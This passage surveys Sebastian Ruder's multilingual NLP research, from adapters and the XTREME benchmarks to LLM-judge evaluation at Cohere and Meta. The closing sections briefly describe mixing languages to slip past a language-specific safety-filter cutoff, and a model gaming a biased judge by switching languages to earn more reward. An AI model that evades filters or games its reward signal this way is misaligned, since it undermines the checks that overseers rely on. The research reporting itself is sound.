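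MAD-X also adapts the word vectors, because a vocabulary shared by 100 languages suits Quechua poorly. The model uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict words, so this adapter needs an exact inverse. The adapter splits each vector into halves $e_1$ and $e_2$ and computes $o_1 = F(e_2) + e_1$ and $o_2 = G(o_1) + e_2$. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the original halves, whatever functions $F$ and $G$ are.

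Pfeiffer and colleagues tested named entity recognition on all 256 pairings of 16 languages. MAD-X averaged 38.2 F1, compared with 32.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, XLM-R. With task adapters alone, the average was only 29.8, so the improvement over fine-tuning depended on the language adapters. The invertible adapters among them contributed 0.6 points.

MAD-X helped less when built on mBERT instead of XLM-R, raising the average only from 37.1 to 38.6. Pfeiffer and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training all of XLM-R on unlabelled text in the target language before fine-tuning it. This was essentially ULMFiT's second stage with a new language in place of a new domain. With English as the source, it scored 54.8 and MAD-X scored 55.0. But the simpler method needs a separate copy of a 270-million-parameter model for each target language, while MAD-X adds about 8 million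 parameters. The simpler method's advantage also mostly disappeared for languages with little text. On question answering in 11 languages, nearly all with large Wikipedias, MAD-X was only about as good as ordinary fine-tuning. MAD-X also can't help a language with no written text to train on.

### XTREME and XTREME-R

Results like these were hard to compare while each group chose its own tasks and languages. XTREME combined nine existing datasets covering 40 languages. The tasks included classifying sentences, labelling parts of speech, recognising names, answering questions and finding a sentence's translation in a large collection. Developers could pretrain on any unlabelled text but took their task labels from English. Each task's score was an average over its languages, and the overall score was the average of the nine task scores.

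XLM-R had the highest zero-shot score, 68.2. On sentence classification and question answering, it scored 14.3 points lower in other languages than in English, compared with 21.1 points lower for mBERT. On part-of-speech tagging, its gap was 24.3 points. Hu and colleagues also found that mBERT's accuracy on most tasks correlated strongly with the size of a language's Wikipedia.

Such an average can hide complete failure in a few languages. XLM-R's average of 65.4 for name recognition includes 84.0 for Dutch, 33.6 for Yoruba and 1.3 for Thai. Raising the Thai score to 65 would have increased the overall XTREME score by less than 0.2 points. All the zero-shot models scored below 4 on Thai, which suggests a problem with how the dataset divides Thai text, but the average doesn't show this either. Four of the nine tasks included no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. The appendix did list the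 full results for each language.

A year later, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) found in *XTREME-R* that the average score had risen from 55.8 to 81.4, mostly because sentence retrieval had improved from 47.7 to 92.7. Question answering and word labelling had barely improved. The researchers dropped two tasks that had become too easy and added three harder ones, including one that required finding answers in a pool of text in several languages without favouring text in the question's language. XTREME-R had ten tasks and 50 languages.

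Its main answer to the objection was a set of diagnostic tests, built from sentence templates that translators put into 50 languages. One template states that one person is smaller than another and asks who is less small. XLM-R failed 23.7% of the tests in English, 83.0% in Swahili, 99.9% in Yoruba and all of them in Wolof. In Basque it failed every comparison question but only 17.5% of the questions about jobs and nationalities. The tests showed these failures clearly but did not count towards the leaderboard score, which was still an average.

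### African languages and MasakhaNER

Ruder and colleagues acknowledged that XTREME-R had few African languages and blamed a shortage of labelled data. Ruder was already helping to produce such data at DeepMind. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote with several dozen others, presented a dataset for recognising names in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. He continued this work when he joined Google Research, where he announced a focus on sub-Saharan Africa.

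XTREME's name labels came from an automatic procedure that transferred English annotations to other languages through Wikipedia links. For MasakhaNER, native speakers marked people, places, organisations and dates in local news. They were unpaid volunteers from the Masakhane community, and all became co-authors. The data showed difficulties that don't appear in English. Amharic script has no capital letters to signal a name, and the ten languages spell "Nigeria" in six ways.

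Adelani and colleagues report perfect agreement between annotators for four of the languages, but the annotators had discussed and resolved their differences first. In the follow-up, agreement on Nigerian Pidgin rose from 0.648 to 0.966, where 1 is perfect, after a coordinator went through the disagreements with the annotators.

That follow-up, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), covered 20 languages, paid its annotators and lists Ruder at Google Research. Its results also cast doubt on XTREME's use of English as the only source language, because transferring from the best source language instead raised zero-shot F1 by 14 points on average. One likely reason is grammar and spelling. In isiZulu, isiXhosa and chiShona, the capital letter comes after a prefix, as in the languages' own names, and a model trained on English has not seen this pattern. A developer who doesn't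 know in advance which source language is best would gain at most those 14 points, and Adelani and colleagues describe how to choose it as an open question. *AfroBench* (2023) later used the original dataset to test LLMs, prompting them to list the names in a text.

### XTREME-UP and PaLM 2

In XTREME-R, Ruder and his co-authors defended zero-shot testing as the best way to measure what a model had learned about other languages in pretraining. By 2023, he and his colleagues at Google considered it less useful in practice, because speakers of most languages can label at least a little data. XTREME had already shown that 1,000 labeled examples in the target language raised mBERT's score on name recognition from 62.2 to 77.9.

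In *XTREME-UP* (2023), Ruder, Clark and colleagues limited the training data in each under-represented language to the amount they estimated a trained annotator could label in eight hours. For translation, at four minutes a sentence, that meant 120 sentences. They also chose tasks that would be useful to speakers, whereas XTREME had used whatever datasets existed. The new tasks included recognizing speech, reading scanned books, completing words as people type and converting text between scripts.

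| | XTREME | XTREME-R | XTREME-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 40 | 50 | 88, all under-represented |
| Tasks | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Labels for training | English | English | About 8 hours' worth per language, plus unlimited data in high-resource languages |
| Score | Average over tasks | Average, with separate diagnostics | Average over under-represented languages only |

The average no longer included English and other well-resourced languages, so they couldn't raise it, but it could still hide one weak language among many. Ruder and his colleagues knew of alternatives, such as weighting languages by their number of speakers or measuring inequality between them, but preferred a figure that was easy to understand. They published the results for each language separately and warned against relying on the average alone.

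In their tests, ByT5, which processes text as individual bytes, did better than mT5, a model of the same size that processes pieces of words. ByT5 scored 84.0 against 74.0 on African names and 27.6 against 12.7 on completing words. Flan-PaLM, a Google LLM about 100 times larger, scored 12.9 on the names with five examples in its prompt. It had far fewer examples to learn from than ByT5 and mT5, which were fine-tuned, and only 22% of its pretraining data was not in English. However, it beat both models at translation.

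The next model in that series was PaLM 2. Google's 2023 report on it lists Ruder among its many authors, but his dblp record does not show what he contributed.

### The gap in 2026

Developers have long since replaced the models in these comparisons, but large differences between languages remain. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open-weight models on grammar in 101 languages. Each test presents two sentences that differ in one inflection, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Before any chat training, the largest model in each family averaged 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least.

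The bottom group exaggerates the problem for today's users because it includes Gothic, which nobody speaks any more. Scores averaged 83.2% for the 20 languages in the group above, which include Gujarati and Welsh. Even TinyAya, a small Cohere model designed for broad language coverage, scored 97.6% in the top group and 62.1% in the bottom group. These figures cover only grammar and leave out closed commercial models, which may do better.

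Chat training lowered the average by about three points in both the top and bottom groups. In the bottom group, that was nearly a fifth of the models' margin over guessing. Some of the measured gap comes from the test itself. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction in the same language before each sentence, scores rose, and they rose most for the languages with the least data.

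## Evaluating language models in many languages: work at Cohere and Meta

The XTREME benchmarks mostly scored short answers against an answer key. Chat models write whole paragraphs, which can be factually correct and still be in the wrong language or read like a poor translation. Much of Ruder's research at Cohere and Meta is about measuring these faults.

### The May 2024 post on evaluation

In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, Ruder (2024) argued that public benchmarks had become unreliable, partly because models were surpassing human performance on them faster. This took more than 20 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only one or two years on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks.

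Test data also leak into training, because developers train models on much of the internet and most benchmarks are online. Ruder cites evidence that Aquila2 and Qwen models can reproduce examples from two maths benchmarks word for word, including test questions. Developers may also tune a model to a well-known test, since slightly higher scores can attract investors or customers. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school maths questions, Mistral and Phi models did about 10% worse on them than on the originals.

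Ruder was also wary of LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. If a developer trains a model on text from GPT-4 and GPT-4 then grades its answers, the model can score well by imitating GPT-4's style. Ruder warned that such a model might do worse when people test it, because it copies GPT-4's style but not its accuracy.

Ruder concluded that users should test models on the work they want done. He wanted people to write test questions from scratch, replace them regularly, and assume that models have been trained on every earlier test and will exploit any loophole. He expected organisations to keep such tests private, because publishing them would make them unreliable.

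Few users can compare dozens of models themselves, so Ruder gave qualified support to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors talk to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Formatting or humour can sway voters, and the conversations cover a narrow range of subjects, but developers can't train on the questions in advance. Ruder had a stake in the ranking. Cohere's Command R+ had become the highest-placed model with downloadable weights a month earlier, as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*, and Ruder had put that result in the subtitle of a newsletter issue.

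His forecast that people would rely less on public benchmarks has only partly come true. Cohere still used public multilingual benchmarks to compare its TinyAya models with rivals in March 2026. A competition run by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) came closer to what he wanted. It tested LLMs on five kinds of problem in 30 languages, using both human assessment and automatic scoring. Private testing is hard to measure from outside, but Cohere researchers used an internal set of 150 difficult prompts in the quantization study described below.

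### The Aya dataset and the Command models

Ruder was one of many contributors to Cohere's datasets and models. Fluent speakers wrote instructions and answers in 65 languages for the Aya dataset, and the project had collaborators in 119 countries. A larger companion collection contains 513 million examples in 114 languages, most of them adapted from existing datasets. Ruder also co-wrote the report on Aya 23, a family of open models for 23 languages. According to Cohere For AI's *C4AI Newsletter* (2024), he helped judge Expedition Aya, a six-week contest in which 28 teams worked on multilingual projects.

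The Command models were Cohere's commercial line. Cohere For AI (2024) released the weights of Command R, which has 35 billion parameters and was designed to write in 10 languages. Command R+ is about three times as large. Ruder and his colleagues used both models to study faults that English-only testing would miss.

### Language confusion

Language confusion is a model's failure to answer in the language the user wants. Someone who writes in Arabic might get an answer entirely in English, an Arabic answer with an English paragraph, or an Arabic sentence with a stray English word. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this in 15 languages. Ruder was one of three researchers who contributed equally to the paper.

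In 2,600 of the prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same one. Another 4,500 are in English and ask for an answer in a different language. A language-identification program checks each line of the answer, and a second test looks for stray words:

$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

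Here $R$ is the set of all answers, $E_L$ is the set of answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ is the set of answers with a stray word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of answers with every line in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those answers that have no stray words. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in pure Arabic, its LPR is 1% and its WPR is 100%. The benchmark also reports the harmonic mean of the two, which in this case is about 2%.

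The word test is fairly crude. It checks for English dictionary words in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic or Korean, but in Latin-script languages it checks only for characters from other scripts, so a French answer containing an English word would pass.

The table gives average pass rates in percent. The last column covers only languages in non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Lines, same language as prompt | Lines, language requested in English | Words, same language as prompt |
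|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 |
| Command R, August 2024 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 99.4 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 |

Llama 3 did not answer any Korean prompt entirely in Korean. The updated Command R improved greatly, but Cohere released it after its researchers had published the benchmark, so the company may have tuned it with the benchmark in mind. That would be less worrying than tuning for an exam, because users want answers in the language they ask for.

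Part of the cause is how models choose words. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. Marchisio and colleagues examined Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine places where it slipped into English. At those places, the software was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Nine slips are a small sample, but the results of a larger test were consistent with them. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance, from 0 to 1 reduced Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

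Training matters more for keeping whole lines in the right language. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Command R, which had no chat training, on English instructions alone, and its line-level pass rate on same-language prompts fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the instructions were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. This mixture did not help when English prompts requested another language (78.2%, against 78.3% with English instructions alone), perhaps because those prompts mainly require the model to follow an English instruction. The mixture also lowered the word-level pass rate from 98.7% to 95.5%.

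Adding worked examples to the prompt also had mixed effects. Five examples raised the base model's line-level rate to 99.0%. For the finished Command R, one example improved results on requests for an answer in another language (68.1% to 82.9%) but sharply worsened same-language answers (98.6% to 68.3%). Developers would therefore need to know which kind of request to expect.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces the language switches to particular neurons in the last layers and shows that editing them reduced confusion while preserving answer quality. That year, Ruder, Marchisio and two co-authors found a related problem with Arabic dialects, which LLMs understood better than they wrote, mainly because the models tended to avoid using them.

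### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Speakers of under-represented languages often have little computing power, so they may depend on it most. The simplest method divides each weight in a matrix $W$ by a scale $\Delta$ and rounds to a whole number:

$$W_Q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{W}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

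$N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.7 and $N$ is 4, then $\Delta$ is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, which is later converted back to 0.3. With 8 bits, the result would be about 0.342. Going from the usual 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory the weights take up to just over a quarter.

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash et al., 2024), with Ruder as senior author, compared quantized models with the originals. Automatic tests covered exam questions, school maths, translation and language confusion. Native speakers also compared pairs of answers to two sets of 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

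The table shows the percentage change for Command R+ when it is quantized to 4 bits with a more careful method, which gives each small group of weights its own scale. The Korean figure for automatic evaluation excludes maths.

| Language | Automatic tests | GPT-4, hard prompts | People, hard prompts | People, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3 | −10.5 | −16.6 | −9.4 |
| Spanish | −0.5 | −16.6 | −4.6 | −1.4 |
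| Japanese | −1.7 | −15.3 | −16.0 | +2.6 |
| Korean | −0.6 | −5.8 | −4.6 | −8.0 |

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage. The evidence for an underestimate is convincing, but the automatic and human figures are on different scales. An automatic figure of −1.7% means a slightly lower test score. The human figure is the quantized model's win rate relative to 50%, so −16% means it won 42% of the comparisons. A small but consistent loss of quality could produce that result. With 150 prompts, chance alone could also move a win rate by about eight points, so the French and Japanese results are borderline individually. The average over the four languages (−10.5%) is stronger evidence.

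The human ratings also don't show less harm to English, which fell by 7.4% on the hard prompts and 10.0% on the easier ones, where the other languages fell by an average of 4.1%. The evidence for unequal harm comes from automatic tests, especially maths. At 4 bits, Command R lost 13.1% of its maths score in other languages but only 2.2% in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for another quantization method, which uses a sample text to decide which weights get more bits. The size of the disparity may therefore depend on the method and the model.

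### MENLO

At Meta, Ruder worked on judging whether a model's answer sounds as if a native speaker wrote it. Translated tests are poorly suited to this. He had already co-written Global MMLU, which translated an English exam into 42 languages and found that models' rankings changed when they were scored only on the culturally sensitive questions. For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues instead had native speakers translate and adapt prompts for 47 language varieties, including several varieties of English and Spanish, and Hindi written in Latin letters.

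The design draws on a theory from sociolinguistics that speakers adjust their style to their audience. The prompts therefore often specify a local setting, and the annotators rate four dimensions of the answers:

| Dimension | What annotators assess |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the answer is clear, coherent and grammatical |
| Tone | Whether it is helpful, engaging and fair |
| Localised tone | Whether it uses local expressions and suits the culture, for example when asking for a second helping at a family dinner |
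| Localised factuality | Whether it is correct and complete about local matters, such as preparations for a holiday |

The dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. At least three people rated each pair, giving each answer a grade from 1 to 5, for 81,014 annotations in total. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.84:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

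$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their grades were paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so MENLO's 0.84 means its annotators' disagreement was 16% of what would be expected by chance. The alpha for PARIKSHA, a comparable dataset for 10 Indian languages, was 0.54. MENLO's annotators had detailed grading rules, passed screening tests and received feedback from experts. Their high alpha shows that they applied the rules consistently, but other native speakers might have different tastes.

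Whitehouse and colleagues then tested eight LLMs as judges on more than 1,700 of the pairs. When GPT-4.1 graded each answer separately, its grades matched the human preference (first better, second better or tie) in 41.7% of pairs. When it saw both answers together and graded each, its grades matched in 59.2%. Seeing both answers together improved all eight models' agreement with the human preferences, by 10 to 18 percentage points. Including three graded examples in the prompt helped much less.

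This is probably because the other answer gives the judge a standard of comparison. Detailed grading rules helped judges that saw one answer more than judges that saw two, which would make sense if the second answer already provided some of the same guidance. Separate grading can also miss a small difference by giving both answers a 4. Such ties can't fully explain the improvement, because the individual grades also became more accurate.

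The researchers next trained two judges with reinforcement learning. Each judge reasoned about a pair, assigned grades $s_A$ and $s_B$, and received a reward based on the human grades $g_A$ and $g_B$:

$$R = r(s_A, g_A) + r(s_B, g_B) + \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{sign}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{sign}(g_A - g_B)\right]$$

Here $r$ is 1 for the exact grade, 0.5 for a grade one step away, and 0 otherwise. The last term adds 1 for the right preference. If the human grades are 4 and 2 and the judge gives 5 and 2, the score is 2.5 out of a possible 3. Badly formatted answers lose points.

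This training raised the preference accuracy of Llama 4 Scout from 56.3% to 62.6%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 57.1% to 60.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the grades raised Scout's accuracy to 60.1% but reduced Qwen's to 53.7%, probably because it skipped the reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the best judge as comparable to human annotators. Accuracy again varied widely across languages. The trained Qwen judge reached 82.1% in Turkish but 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali, not much better than guessing among three outcomes. The judges still had difficulty with local facts, and the researchers suggest giving them access to search.

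For the final test, they used the Qwen judge as a reward model, a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B to write answers that the judge would grade highly, leaving out local factuality. Other LLM judges and human raters then compared its answers with those of the original model. In the 10 languages that people checked, the results were:

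| | Average grade before | Average grade after | New model preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Scout judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| Human raters | 3.31 | 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The judge's estimate of the improvement was more than twice the human raters'. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores to a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. This is a milder case of a problem Ruder had warned about in 2024. A model trained to score well with one LLM had been rated more favorably by other LLMs than by people, although people also found it better overall. Scout also gave the lowest estimate of the three judges across all 47 varieties, a gain of 0.78 points compared with GPT-4.1's 1.16. Training on human grades may therefore reduce the exaggeration.

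The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and Ruder spoke on the same subject at the Workshop on Multilingual and Multicultural Evaluation in Rabat that March. The team released the whole dataset, which lets others check the results but also exposes the test to the leakage Ruder had described in 2024.

### How far LLM judges can be trusted

Ruder had helped test reward models across languages before MENLO. For M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues translated an English benchmark into 23 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations and remove unsuitable prompts. Each of the roughly 2,870 items has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, and a model passes if it rates the good answer higher.

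Every model scored lower in other languages than in English. LLMs prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average, while the other kinds of reward model lost more than 8%. Some of the loss came from the translations, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google's raised scores by 1–3%. Models also chose differently between the same two answers when the language changed, mostly in open-ended chat and less often in reasoning or safety, where the right choice is clearer.

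An evaluator can pick the better of two answers without grading consistently across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used M-RewardBench to compare the scores that eight evaluators gave the same content in different languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, LLM judges' average grades differed between languages by up to about half a point, with Hindi and Hebrew among the highest and French, Italian and Spanish among the lowest. Reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text).

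This matters when a developer uses one cut-off score for every language, as a safety filter might. One reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, so it looked similarly reliable in both. With the same cut-off, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A separate cut-off for each language would help, but users can get around it by mixing languages. When Zhou and colleagues placed Hindi content inside English text, a language detector classified 44% of the prompts as English.

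The evaluators generally gave higher scores when the text was less predictable to them, but this did not explain all of the difference. Translation may account for some of it. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators produced M-RewardBench's translations, but its creators say they used Google Translate. Still, clumsy translations would be more likely to lower a score than raise it, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

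In 2025 Ruder and four co-authors tested LLMs on questions that divide people. The models could give balanced answers when asked directly, but tended to take a side when they acted as judges.

MENLO's training method avoids part of the language bias because it compares answers to the same prompt. If a judge scores Hindi answers too generously, they all benefit equally. This protection fails if the model switches language and the judge does not penalize the switch. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could then earn a higher reward by answering in a language that the judge scores more generously, and training would encourage language confusion.
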